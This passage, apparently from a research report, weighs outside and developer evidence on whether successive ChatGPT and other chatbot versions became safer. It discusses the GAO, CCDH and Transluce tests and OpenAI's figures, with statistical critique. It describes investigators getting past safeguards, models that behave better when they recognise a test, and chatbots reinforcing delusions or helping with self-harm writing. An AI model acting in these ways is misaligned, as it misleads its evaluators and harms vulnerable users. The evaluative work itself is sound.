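The delay depends on more than the amount of testing. GAO made only four attempts but took longer to publish than CCDH and CNN, which collected hundreds of answers. This was partly because GAO had to check the plans and wait for the companies' comments.

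In all three cases, ChatGPT had changed by the time the results appeared. Outside testers should plan for this. If they keep their prompts and scoring rules ready, they can rerun a smaller set of prompts in the week before publication. Without that second run, only the developer will be able to say anything about the current version.

### What a superseded result still establishes

GAO's investigators obtained their information from products that anyone with a subscription could use that spring. Other people may have obtained similar information then, and a later update cannot take it back. This matters for questions about the past, such as whether a company released a product too early or whether a particular user could have received dangerous help from it.

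The result is also evidence about the developer's checks. OpenAI told ABC News that it rigorously tests its safeguards, internally and with outside experts. Yet investigators without special access obtained three answers that the company says fell short of its policies. This is one of the firmest findings in the exercise because it does not depend on GAO's judgment of the plans.

It is less clear why the checks did not prevent those answers. The developer may have missed the weakness, or it may have known about it and released the model anyway because it considered the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic's statement that any single protection can be defeated suggests that developers expect some failures of this kind. An outsider who sees only the failure cannot tell which explanation is right. The difference matters because a developer that missed the weakness needs better tests, while one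 that knew about it raises the question of how much risk developers should be allowed to accept on the public's behalf.

In March 2026, OpenAI answered CCDH and CNN's test on violence by saying that it had updated GPT-5.1. According to ABC News, GAO assigned the chatbots to scenarios in April, so its investigators obtained attack-planning information from ChatGPT at about the time of OpenAI's reply or soon afterwards. The two tests used different requests, and GAO's investigators deliberately tried to get past the safeguards, so the update may well have fixed what CCDH and CNN had found. But anyone who took the March reply to mean that ChatGPT no longer helped with planning violence would have been wrong. The reply that GPT-6 is safer deserves the same caution until someone outside the company has tested it.

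None of this evidence gives the current failure rate. GAO's test could not measure a failure rate even for the spring versions, and a newer model's rate might be lower, unchanged or higher. The 9,000 responses that McBain and colleagues collected allow a good estimate for the 2024 models, but applying that estimate to GPT-5 requires an assumption about how much the models have changed.

How safe that assumption is depends on what caused the failure. Some failures come from a narrow gap that a developer can close in one update, such as a filter that doesn't recognise a certain type of request. Others come from a problem that the newer model probably shares. For example, a chatbot cannot tell whether a question comes from an engineer or an attacker, so users who lie about the purpose of a request will probably remain a problem for several generations of models. GAO's findings seem to include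 at least some failures of the second kind, which is a reason to doubt that replacing the model has removed the danger entirely. But this is an inference about the new version, and weaker evidence than a test.

Whether an old result is good enough therefore depends on the decision it will be used for. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on AI safety and is considering a requirement for more rigorous testing. The spring results are relevant to that decision even if every tested model is no longer in use, because they show that developers' own checks let these failures through. A school deciding in November whether to let its pupils use ChatGPT needs to know how the current version behaves, and it cannot learn that from GAO's report.

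## Developers' own evidence of improvement

A developer can test a new version before release and usually still has the old one for comparison. OpenAI has published three comparisons relevant to the disputes about ChatGPT: a replay of GAO's requests, before-and-after figures from October 2025 on conversations with people in distress, and results from May 2026 on risks that emerge over long conversations. OpenAI is easier to criticise than the other three developers in the GAO test partly because it has published numbers that outsiders can examine.

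### The replay of GAO's requests

When OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses, GPT-6 Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK. FedScoop reported that the model refused the prompts behind all three responses that OpenAI had found inadequate.

"Generally" suggests that some responses did not improve. Neither outlet reports how many did not, how often each version refused, or how OpenAI decided that an alternative was safer. The result for the three inadequate responses is more precise, but three refusals, like GAO's four attempts, are weak evidence of how often a model refuses. If OpenAI sent each prompt once, three refusals rule out only a failure rate above about 63 per cent on such prompts, at 95 per cent confidence (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

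Luck could also make the new model look better than the old one. OpenAI chose these three prompts because ChatGPT had answered them badly. If the spring version gave a bad answer to each prompt one time in five, it would handle all three acceptably on a second attempt about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). To rule this out, OpenAI would have to run the prompts several times on both versions. It has the prompts and presumably still has the old model, but neither outlet mentions such a test.

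GAO's finding concerned whole series of answers, so refusal counts also cannot show whether a newer model has fixed the problem. The model might refuse or redirect 90 per cent of the prompts and still reveal enough in the remaining tenth to help a person plan an attack. Someone would have to read its responses together to judge whether it had.

### Why a replay is easier than a live test

A chatbot bases each answer on the whole conversation so far, so a developer testing a new model on an old conversation has to decide how much of it to replay. If the developer sends each message alone, the new model loses the context that made the request look innocent or suspicious. If the developer includes the old model's replies, the new model has to continue from help it might have refused to give. The developer can also send only the user's messages, in order, and let the new model answer each one.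 But after the first refusal, the next message may refer to an answer that the new model never gave. Any of these choices could change the result, and the press accounts do not identify which one OpenAI made.

Whichever method the developer uses, the recorded messages don't change in response to the new model's replies, whereas a live tester changes course after a refusal. GAO's investigators did this with all four chatbots, adapting their prompts to find weaknesses in the versions available that spring. GPT-6 Astra may have different weaknesses, and messages written in response to another model's answers are unlikely to reveal them.

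Replaying a single dangerous request can miss failures that trying many wordings would reveal. Suppose a new model refuses 95 per cent of dangerous requests, however the user words them. It would probably refuse the replayed request, but a person who tried 40 different wordings would get at least one harmful answer with probability 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent, if the attempts were independent. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one wording will probably refuse similar ones. The true probability could therefore be much lower, but it can't be estimated from the replay alone.

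If a model fails a replay, that is strong evidence that the weakness persists, but a pass shows only that the model resists the requests that worked before. Had GPT-6 Astra given the same three inadequate answers, OpenAI would have known at once that it had not fixed the problem. A replay is therefore a sensible minimum check after any update.

OpenAI already uses tests that come closer to what GAO did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, has separate sections for static and multi-turn tests of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safeguards) and also covers mental-health tests with simulated adversarial users. OpenAI could give a simulated user the goal of GAO's investigators instead of their exact prompts, and have it try a different approach after each refusal. OpenAI would still be testing its own product, but the test would include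 the persistence that made GAO's attempts succeed.

The replay was also already going out of date when the public learned of it, because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, the day before GAO's report became public. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted when the two new models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". By OpenAI's own account, at least one newer model had become easier to misuse at some stage, and the company then tried to correct this. thezvi considers the problem only partly fixed. The good result for GPT-6 Astra may not hold for GPT-6.2, and OpenAI would have to repeat the replay to find out.

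### The October 2025 figures

The figures OpenAI published on 27 October 2025 are based on much more testing. For each of three kinds of conversation, the company estimated how often ChatGPT gave undesired responses in live use, asked clinicians to judge responses to difficult cases, and ran an automated test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations. A response counted as undesired if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's written guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations.

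| | Self-harm and suicide | Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | Emotional reliance on the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated fall in undesired responses in live use, compared with the August GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses in clinicians' review, compared with GPT-4o | 52% (630 responses) | 39% (677 responses) | 42% (507 responses) |
| Acceptable responses in the automated test, August GPT-5 to October GPT-5 | 77% to 91% | 27% to 92% | 50% to 97% |
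| Fall in failures in the automated test (calculated from the row above) | 61% | 89% | 94% |

The live figure for self-harm does not isolate the effect of the new model. OpenAI says it observed the 65 per cent fall as it rolled out "additional safeguards and the improved model". By then, for example, it was also sending some sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. The figure is therefore closer to what users experienced than a test of the model alone would be, but it does not show how much of the improvement would remain without the other safeguards. KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, credited the whole fall to the updated model.

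The clinicians came from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists that OpenAI built. More than 170 of them contributed to the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses from the new model and earlier ones. OpenAI calls the reviewers independent, but members of the network also advised the company and wrote ideal responses for it, and OpenAI does not say whether the reviewers had done this too. It also does not say whether they knew which model wrote each response. Reviewers who know which version is meant to be better may rate it more favorably.

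Two clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases, which OpenAI describes as fair reliability. Some agreement happens by chance, and how much depends on the share of responses marked undesirable. If two clinicians each marked half the responses as undesirable at random, they would agree 50 per cent of the time. If each marked a fifth, they would agree 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and 71 per cent would be hardly better than chance. OpenAI does not give the share of undesirable responses, so readers cannot tell how much agreement to expect by chance.

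Disagreement among clinicians can make an improvement look smaller than it was. If each clinician misjudged 15 per cent of responses at random, two of them would agree about 75 per cent of the time. If undesired responses really fell from 40 per cent to 10, the clinicians would record a fall from 43 per cent to 22, so a true reduction of 75 per cent would look like one of about 49 per cent. If the errors were random, the improvement may therefore have been larger than the 52 per cent OpenAI reported. Errors that favoured one version would be a more serious problem, so it matters whether the reviewers knew which model produced each response.

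The different baselines also make it hard to judge progress over a longer period. The 65 and 52 per cent falls for self-harm came from different sets of conversations, one drawn from live use and the other selected for difficulty. If they had come from the same conversations, they would imply that the August GPT-5 gave about 37 per cent more undesired responses than GPT-4o (0.48 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 1.37). Because they did not, the figures neither show a regression in August nor rule one out. Only a comparison of GPT-4o and both versions of GPT-5 on the same prompts could settle the question.

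The automated test and the live estimate both used the August GPT-5 as their baseline. For self-harm they roughly agree, with a fall of 61 per cent in the test and 65 per cent in live use. For severe symptoms the test shows a much larger fall, 89 per cent against 65. Some difference is to be expected, because the test cases were chosen as likely to produce bad answers. But OpenAI also used its guides both to teach the model and to track its performance. A model that learns to follow a guide will score well when a grader applies the same guide, even where its answers help users less than the score suggests. The clinicians' review is a partial check on this, but its baseline was GPT-4o, so it cannot confirm the size of the gain over the August GPT-5.

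### What a fall of 65 per cent leaves out

For live use, OpenAI gives only the relative reduction, which is the fall in the failure rate as a percentage of the old rate. It does not give the absolute reduction, which is the fall in percentage points, so a reader cannot work out how often ChatGPT still responds badly.

OpenAI's figures can show the difference this makes. The company estimates that about 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose, for simplicity, that each of these users receives one response that matters.

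| Assumed rate of bad responses before the update | Bad responses before | Bad responses after a 65 per cent fall | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 30 | About 10 | 1.3 percentage points |
| 40% | 600 | 210 | 26 percentage points |

After the update, about one person in 143 still gets a bad response in the first case, and about one in seven in the second. Both are falls of 65 per cent, but a parent or a regulator might reasonably accept the first product and reject the second. KTNV's report repeated the 65 and 52 per cent falls without a starting rate, so its viewers could not tell how common bad responses still were.

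OpenAI does give rates for its automated self-harm test, in which acceptable responses rose from 77 to 91 per cent. It could accurately have called this a gain of 14 percentage points, an 18 per cent rise in acceptable responses or a 61 per cent fall in failures, and each wording gives a different impression. A reader given only the 61 per cent figure might not realise that the new version still failed on 9 per cent of these difficult cases.

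OpenAI may have a good reason to publish only a relative figure for live use. Its system has to find the relevant conversations among a vast number of others, and it flags some harmless ones by mistake. Suppose 500 of every million messages concern suicide or self-harm. A system that found 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the rest would return 450 relevant messages and about 1,000 irrelevant ones. If ChatGPT answered 20 per cent of the relevant messages badly and none of the others, the measured failure rate would be about 6 per cent instead of 20 per cent. But if the true rate then fell by 65 per cent and the mix of flagged messages stayed the same, the measured rate would also fall by 65 per cent.

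So a relative figure can be accurate even when an error makes the absolute one misleading. But it becomes unreliable if the mix of flagged messages changes, for instance because the company adjusts its detection system between the two measurements or different people start using the product. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially for such reasons and that future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones. It could still have published a range for the starting rate and explained the uncertainty. Even a rough range would have shown whether ChatGPT was closer to the first or second row of the table.

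### The 2026 update on long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes work on conversations in which a request looks ordinary by itself but is worrying given what the user said earlier. The company trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within one conversation. For signs spread over several conversations, it added safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier messages. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

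OpenAI tested the update on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. In long single conversations, this "safe-response performance" improved by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not name the model behind these two figures. A different test, in which the warning signs were spread across several conversations, used GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT. Its performance improved by 39 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 52 per cent for harm to others.

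OpenAI gives no starting rates and does not say whether these are relative gains or percentage points. The most natural reading is that the rate of safe responses rose by half in relative terms, but "improved by 50%" could also mean 50 points, or half as many failures. If the old version had responded safely in 40 per cent of cases, the new rate would depend on the reading as follows:

| Meaning of the gain | Safe responses after a 50 per cent gain | Safe responses after a 16 per cent gain |
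|---|---|---|
| Relative rise in safe responses | 60% | About 46% |
| Rise in percentage points | 90% | 56% |
| Relative fall in failures | 70% | About 50% |

The figures do put an upper limit on how well the old version performed. Because a success rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, a relative rise of 50 per cent requires a starting rate of two thirds or lower, and a rise of 50 percentage points requires one of 50 per cent or lower. On either reading, the version before the update failed in at least a third of the long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The limit does not apply if OpenAI meant that the number of failures had halved.

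A larger relative gain also does not necessarily mean a safer result. If the old version had responded safely in 80 per cent of harm-to-others cases, a relative gain of 16 per cent would bring it to about 93 per cent. If it had responded safely in only 30 per cent of self-harm cases, a relative gain of 50 per cent would bring it to 45 per cent. Someone who knew only the gains might think the update had solved more of the self-harm problem, even though ChatGPT would still fail in more than half of those cases.

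These results are also difficult to compare with OpenAI's earlier ones. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its latest models were more than 95 per cent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. A model that already responds safely 95 per cent of the time cannot do so 50 per cent more often, or 50 percentage points more often, so on either reading the May 2026 test must have been harder, the model must have become worse in between, or both. A new and harder test is the more likely explanation, since OpenAI was now looking specifically for risks that became clear only gradually. It is reasonable to make a test harder once models do well on it, but OpenAI would also have to rerun the old test to show whether the October gains had lasted.

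OpenAI also checked the quality of the safety summaries, which averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The averages do not show how many summaries were seriously wrong. If the scale ran from 1 to 5 and every summary scored either 1 or 5 for accuracy, an average of 4.34 would mean that about one in six scored 1. The real distribution is probably less extreme, but a few bad errors matter because a false note could make ChatGPT treat an ordinary user as dangerous or miss someone at risk.

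Making a chatbot more cautious can also make it less useful. OpenAI says that users had no meaningful preference between everyday responses written with and without the summaries, which is some evidence against a general loss of quality. But harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as a novelist's question about a violent scene, would be rare in a sample of everyday conversations, so this result does not show how often ChatGPT now refuses them.

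### How much weight the figures deserve

The best argument for using developers' figures is that outsiders cannot obtain some of them any other way. OpenAI estimates that about 0.05 per cent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A researcher with a random sample of conversations would have to read about 2,000 messages to find one, and OpenAI holds the conversations. Outsiders can write their own test cases, but they cannot know how closely these resemble what people in distress type.

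Developers can also test parts of the product that outsiders may never encounter. A researcher who opens a new account for every prompt, or clears the account's history, would probably never trigger a safety summary. The test might accurately show what a new user sees but miss a safeguard that matters for people who have used ChatGPT for months.

As models improve, they more often recognise when someone is testing them. According to thezvi, OpenAI reported in its account of GPT-6.2 that the Astra version showed more signs of this "evaluation awareness" than GPT-6 Astra. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test scores will overstate how safe it is. Real conversations are not tests, so a before-and-after comparison of live use is less exposed to this error than a replay or a set of invented cases.

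The developer can also report much sooner. OpenAI published its October figures 24 days after the update, while the outside tests by GAO, by CCDH and CNN, and by the RAND-led team took at least three months to appear. Someone deciding whether to use the current version may find a recent figure from an interested party more useful than an independent one about a version that is no longer available.

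OpenAI's evidence calls for caution because the company benefits from a good result, which can matter even if it falsifies nothing. OpenAI chooses the cases, writes the scoring guides, picks the version used for comparison and decides which results to publish. If it measured an ineffective update in 20 ways, on average one measurement would show an improvement by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold, counting only errors in the favourable direction. Readers cannot correct for this unless they know how many measurements the company made. There is no evidence that OpenAI selected its figures in this way, and the large gains in the October automated test are hard to attribute to chance.

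OpenAI has also published unflattering results. Its October figures show that the August version of GPT-5, then less than three months old, responded acceptably in only 27 per cent of the difficult conversations about severe symptoms. But OpenAI published this figure when it already had a better version to compare with the August one, and the low figure made the improvement look larger. People who used the August version while it was the default did not have this warning. OpenAI calls these automated tests new, so it may not have had the figure when it released that version.

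Private prompts are a harder problem because OpenAI, like GAO, has good reason not to publish requests that once produced dangerous answers. Other developers could also train their models to pass a published test. But OpenAI still has access to its private prompts, unlike held-out prompts, which testers keep from the developer so that it cannot train the model on them. Even if a company never copies test cases into its training data, repeatedly adjusting a model and checking it against the same cases may produce a model that does better on those cases than on new ones.

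The quality of the evidence also varies. The October automated test of self-harm responses is the most informative of OpenAI's results because it identifies both versions, uses more than 1,000 cases and gives the rates before and after. It supports the claim that the October version followed OpenAI's guides more often than the August version in difficult conversations. The May 2026 gains show progress, but its size and starting point are unknown. The replay shows that GPT-6 Astra refused three requests that had caused trouble before. This is useful, but it is weak evidence of how the model would respond to a determined user.

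Even the October result is hard for outsiders to confirm. They can put their own difficult questions to the updated product, as the Guardian did after the announcement, but they cannot rerun OpenAI's 1,000 conversations. OpenAI could attribute any additional failures they find to different or harder questions, and finding fewer failures might only mean that their questions were too easy. To check the improvement itself, they would need to test the old and new versions on the same prompts.

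## Outside comparisons of successive versions on the same prompts

Researchers outside OpenAI have compared successive versions of its models since 2023. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. The seven kinds of task included mathematics problems, sensitive or dangerous questions, opinion surveys, medical licensing questions and code writing.

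Over those three months, each model improved at some tasks and got worse at others. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. GPT-4 improved on questions that require linking several facts, while GPT-3.5 got worse. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, which a safety tester might record as an improvement but a user with a harmless question might consider a fault.

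Critics objected that some of these changes were in format, not ability. For example, both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code in June. If a test runs the whole answer as a program, extra marks around correct code make it fail. The prime-number result may not show a loss of ability either. On a set with equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that always gives the same answer scores 50 per cent. GPT-4 might have dropped to 51 per cent because it had stopped working through the problems and usually gave the same answer, even if it could still work through them.

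Chen and colleagues found evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions, and they thought this caused many of the changes. According to Gizmodo, they also said they had found no evidence of large changes beyond fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

A change of format still matters to someone whose software expects bare code, but it isn't a loss of skill. Safety scores can be misread in the same way. If a scoring rule checks for a helpline number, a model's score will improve when it starts adding one, whatever the rest of the answer contains.

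Some answers also change without any update, because chatbots vary their answers at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two rates from Chen and colleagues, 2.8 and 7.0 per cent, for how often the same version gave a different answer when asked again. At those rates, an unchanged model would change between three and eight answers in a test of 120 prompts. The paper also reviews several later studies of changing models and finds that none states how small a change its method could detect.

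Disputes about whether a new version was safer also began in 2023. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 that March, it said the model was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. Popular Science's *OpenAI's newest ChatGPT update can still spread conspiracy theories* reported tests by a watchdog and by the magazine itself, which suggested that GPT-4 might behave more harmfully than GPT-3.5. Both claims could be true, because the magazine's test concerned conspiracy theories, and a model can refuse more requests of one kind while writing more persuasive falsehoods in response to another.

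### GPT-4o against GPT-5

On 14 October 2025, CCDH published *The Illusion of AI Safety*. The journalist Tom Quinn wrote in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that CCDH researchers sent 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse to GPT-4o and to GPT-5, which had replaced it as ChatGPT's main model in August. Futurism reported that they counted 52 harmful responses from GPT-4o and 63 from GPT-5, which is a rise from 43.3 to 52.5 per cent. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, told The Guardian (2025) that OpenAI had delivered "an 'upgrade' that generates even more potential harm".

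Quinn's headline figure of 99 per cent is almost twice GPT-5's rate of harmful responses, so it must measure something else. CCDH also found that GPT-5 was more likely to continue a risky conversation, which a chatbot can do without adding anything harmful. A model that ends nearly every answer with an offer of more help will score badly on such a measure even when its answers are safe. The offer may still matter to a vulnerable user, but the count of 63 is closer to what most people mean by a dangerous answer.

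CCDH blamed the decline on a new training method called safe completion, according to MLex's *OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (2025). Safe completion trains a model to give as much help as it safely can, whereas the older method trained it mainly to either answer or refuse. The explanation is plausible, since a model that refuses less often has more chances to say something harmful. But GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways, and comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. Isolating the method's effect would require training two models that differ only in the method, which outsiders can't do with OpenAI's models.

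It would also help to count outright refusals separately from answers that contain harmful content. The Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, did this when it tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 alongside 17 open-source models. If refusals fell and harmful content did not rise, that would mean safe completion was working as intended.

### OpenAI's two objections

According to Futurism, OpenAI replied that CCDH had used the API instead of ChatGPT and had tested GPT-5 before OpenAI's early October changes. Both points are relevant, but neither refutes the comparison.

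The API leaves out some of ChatGPT's safeguards, so the counts of harmful responses, 63 for GPT-5 and 52 for GPT-4o, may both overstate what a person using the app would have received. This undermines the comparison only if the app would have improved GPT-5's answers more than GPT-4o's, and the available evidence gives no reason to expect that. In the long conversations that Kirgis and colleagues tested, GPT-4o did much better in the app than through the API, while GPT-5 did slightly worse in the app. CCDH's prompts were very different, but if the same pattern held, GPT-5 would have done even worse relative to GPT-4o in the app.

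CCDH could have avoided the objection by testing both models in the ChatGPT app. Paying users could still choose GPT-4o that autumn, and pasting in 120 prompts for each model would have taken a few days.

OpenAI's point about timing is correct for the current product. The 3 October update came 11 days before CCDH published, so the report described a version that OpenAI had just replaced. But CCDH's main claim was that the August upgrade from GPT-4o to GPT-5 had made ChatGPT more dangerous, which could be true even if GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o by mid-October.

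OpenAI later estimated that its October update reduced failures on self-harm in live use by 65 per cent. The same reduction across all of CCDH's prompts would have cut GPT-5's harmful responses from 63 to about 22, well below GPT-4o's 52. This projection is doubtful for two reasons. The update targeted self-harm, severe psychiatric symptoms and emotional reliance, whereas CCDH also asked about eating disorders and substance abuse. In addition, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, also known as GPT-5 Instant, while the API offers several GPT-5 models. If CCDH tested one of the others, the update would not have changed it.

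Sending the same 120 prompts to the October version would have settled most of this, and either side could have done it.

### Whether the difference could be chance

The simplest way to check the difference is to treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, as if CCDH had sent 120 prompts to GPT-4o and a different 120 to GPT-5. The difference is 63/120 − 52/120, or 9.2 percentage points, and its standard error is:

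√(0.525 × 0.475 ÷ 120 + 0.433 × 0.567 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.064

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 12.6 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −3.4 to +21.8, which includes zero. On this calculation, GPT-5 may have been much worse than GPT-4o on requests of this kind, or slightly better. MLex's summary says that GPT-5 gave "significantly more harmful responses", but the difference between the totals is not statistically significant.

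But CCDH sent both models the same prompts, and the calculation doesn't account for this. Some prompts are so mild that neither model gives a harmful answer, and others cause both to fail. Only prompts where exactly one model gave a harmful answer provide evidence about which is safer.

McNemar's test uses only those prompts. If the two models were equally safe, each of these prompts would be like a coin toss, as likely to go against GPT-5 as against GPT-4o. The test checks whether the split is too uneven for that:

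(prompts where only GPT-5 failed − prompts where only GPT-4o failed)² ÷ (prompts where exactly one failed)

A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level. Prompts on which both models failed are counted in both the 63 and the 52, so they cancel out, and the difference is 11 whatever the individual answers were. The numerator is therefore 11², or 121. The result also depends on the denominator, which cannot be calculated from the totals.

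| Prompts where exactly one model failed | Only GPT-5 failed | Only GPT-4o failed | McNemar statistic | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 11.0 | 0.1% |
| 21 | 16 | 5 | 5.8 | 1.6% |
| 31 | 21 | 10 | 3.9 | 4.8% |
| 33 | 22 | 11 | 3.7 | 5.5% |
| 61 | 36 | 25 | 2.0 | 16% |
| 115 | 63 | 52 | 1.1 | 31% |

The difference is significant only if the models' scores differed on at most 31 prompts, so that GPT-4o did worse on no more than ten. An exact version of the test, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly, lowers the limit to 25 prompts. If the two models' failures had been unrelated, their scores would have differed on about 60 prompts, and the difference would have been far from significant. Models from the same company probably tend to fail on the same requests, so the true number is likely to be below 60, but we can't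 tell from the totals whether it is as low as 31.

Press examples are not enough to fill in the table. Futurism described several requests that GPT-4o refused and GPT-5 fulfilled, including one for fictional writing about suicide and one for advice on hiding an eating disorder. These belong in the second column. The third column requires cases in which GPT-5 was the safer model, and an article about its decline is unlikely to include them. Anyone with CCDH's scores for each prompt could do the count in a few minutes.

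Even a significant result would leave some doubt about individual prompts, because a model may answer the same request differently the next time. If GPT-4o and GPT-5 varied as little as the models that Chen and colleagues tested, random variation would change three to eight answers, too few to explain a net difference of 11. But answers to borderline requests may vary more, and measuring that variation would require repeated runs.

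The CCDH comparison is moderate evidence that the August upgrade made the chatbot less safe on these subjects. It is stronger evidence against the claim that GPT-5 was much safer than GPT-4o. If GPT-5 had answered such requests harmfully half as often as GPT-4o, its expected count would have been about 26, and the actual count of 63 would have been almost impossible.

### Transluce's comparison of 77 variants

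Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, published the largest outside comparison on 31 August 2026. It tested 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI, Thinking Machines and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

Transluce used 157 simulated users instead of fixed prompts. Each was an AI model playing a person with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Each simulated user kept the same profile with every chatbot but replied to what the chatbot had just written. The researchers produced more than 50,000 conversations, averaging about 20 messages each. If they spread these evenly, each user spoke to each variant about four times.

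Unlike replayed messages, a simulated user can react to a refusal. However, no two models receive exactly the same words, so one may have an easier conversation than another because of how the simulated user happened to respond. Only repeating the conversations evens out these differences.

AI models also scored the conversations, checking each one for 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. Transluce added the other half, whose effects are less clear, after noticing them during the study.

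Transluce found that GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69 to 82 per cent of the simulated conversations. The newest models did so in about 2 to 36 per cent. Newer models also helped users reach human support much more often and almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. Conversations with the same simulated user resemble one another, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of conversations. But even with an effective sample of only 50 for each model, the 33-point difference between the worst new result (36 per cent) and the best old one (69 per cent) would have a margin of error of about 18 points.

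The improvement still varied greatly between models. A fall from 82 per cent to 2 removes almost all of the failures, while a fall from 69 to 36 removes about half. The model at 36 per cent was safer than its earlier version but still reinforced delusions in more than a third of these tests. Transluce made many of its simulated users deliberately difficult, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. Progress also differed between developers. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that Chinese models reinforced delusional thinking more often and rarely directed users to human support.

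### What improved and what persisted

The newest models did worst when a user presented something dangerous as a practical task. They were still willing to help with creative writing or role-play about suicide even when details in the conversation suggested that it was about the user. Some also helped with farewell notes. Transluce calls the creative writing a grey area, because novelists make similar requests and a chatbot that refused all of them would be less useful. The hard part is noticing that a particular user is in danger, and Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios' *Study* (2026) that models "aren't great at detecting that".

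CCDH had found in 2025 that GPT-5 would do similar writing, so this weakness appears to have lasted through about a year of updates. In the same period, models became much better at responding to people in obvious crisis. Someone who tested only explicit statements of suicidal intent would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

Axios also reported that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same answer. A model may urge the user to seek support and then supply the harmful material they asked for. Older models more often gave such material without that advice, so this is some progress. But if graders give each answer a single mark, an answer with both elements might count as safe in one study and harmful in another. Transluce scored its 14 behaviours separately, so it could show that support had become more common while some of the harmful help continued.

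OpenAI told Axios that the study "shows encouraging progress". Transluce compared the newer models with older ones through the API, a method OpenAI had objected to when CCDH used it and got an unfavourable result. OpenAI's different response is partly justified, because Transluce also studied the newer models in their apps, with special access from three developers. It found that, apart from banners pointing to sources of help, those models were not generally safer in the app than through the API. This weakens the argument that an API test must make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is.

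### Comparisons on delusional conversations

Two other studies from 2026 compared older and newer models on conversations about delusions. In a preprint posted in April, Luke Nicholls of the City University of New York and colleagues there and at King's College London tested five models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 Instant. According to Futurism's *Certain Chatbots Vastly Worse For AI Psychosis, Study Finds*, the researchers invented a user called Lee, who came to believe the world was a computer simulation, and gave each model the same series of messages from him. They did this at the start of a new conversation, after some earlier discussion, and after a long series of chats.

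GPT-4o readily accepted the beliefs of Lee, an invented user, and the researchers rated it high in risk and low in safety. GPT-5.2 recognised the warning signs and refused to write a letter based on Lee's delusion, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'*. This is a clear improvement, but the evidence comes from only one invented user with one central delusion. The comparison also skips the versions OpenAI released between the two, so it cannot show when the improvement happened. The result is compatible with CCDH's, which concerned the original GPT-5 and direct requests on other subjects.

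*DelusionEval*, a paper published in August 2026, used real chat logs from 18 people and found that newer or larger models did not consistently show fewer behaviours linked to delusions. Some of these behaviours had become less common, but the rates remained high, and longer conversations made harmful responses considerably more frequent.

Part of the disagreement with Transluce probably comes from *DelusionEval*'s use of real conversation logs. Transluce's simulated users started a new conversation with each model, so a cautious model could steer it in a safer direction from the first message. In *DelusionEval*, the earlier part of the conversation is fixed, so a new model has to continue a discussion in which another chatbot may already have encouraged the delusion for hours. A model that is good at not starting such a spiral could still be poor at ending one. Both skills matter because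 people sometimes continue the same conversation after an update, and the new version then has to respond with the old version's messages in its context.

The sample of 18 people is small, and the researchers warn that the participants' problems may not be typical. They published their code but not the logs, which are private, so others can apply the method to their own data but cannot check the results on the original conversations. *DelusionEval* also cautions that a good score would not show that a model is clinically safe, since the test leaves out other kinds of harm to mental health.

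### Versions that are no longer in the app

The developers had removed GPT-4o and other models of its generation from their apps by the time Transluce tested them. Transluce could reach the models only through the API, without the safeguards most users had, and it acknowledges that they may have behaved differently in the apps.

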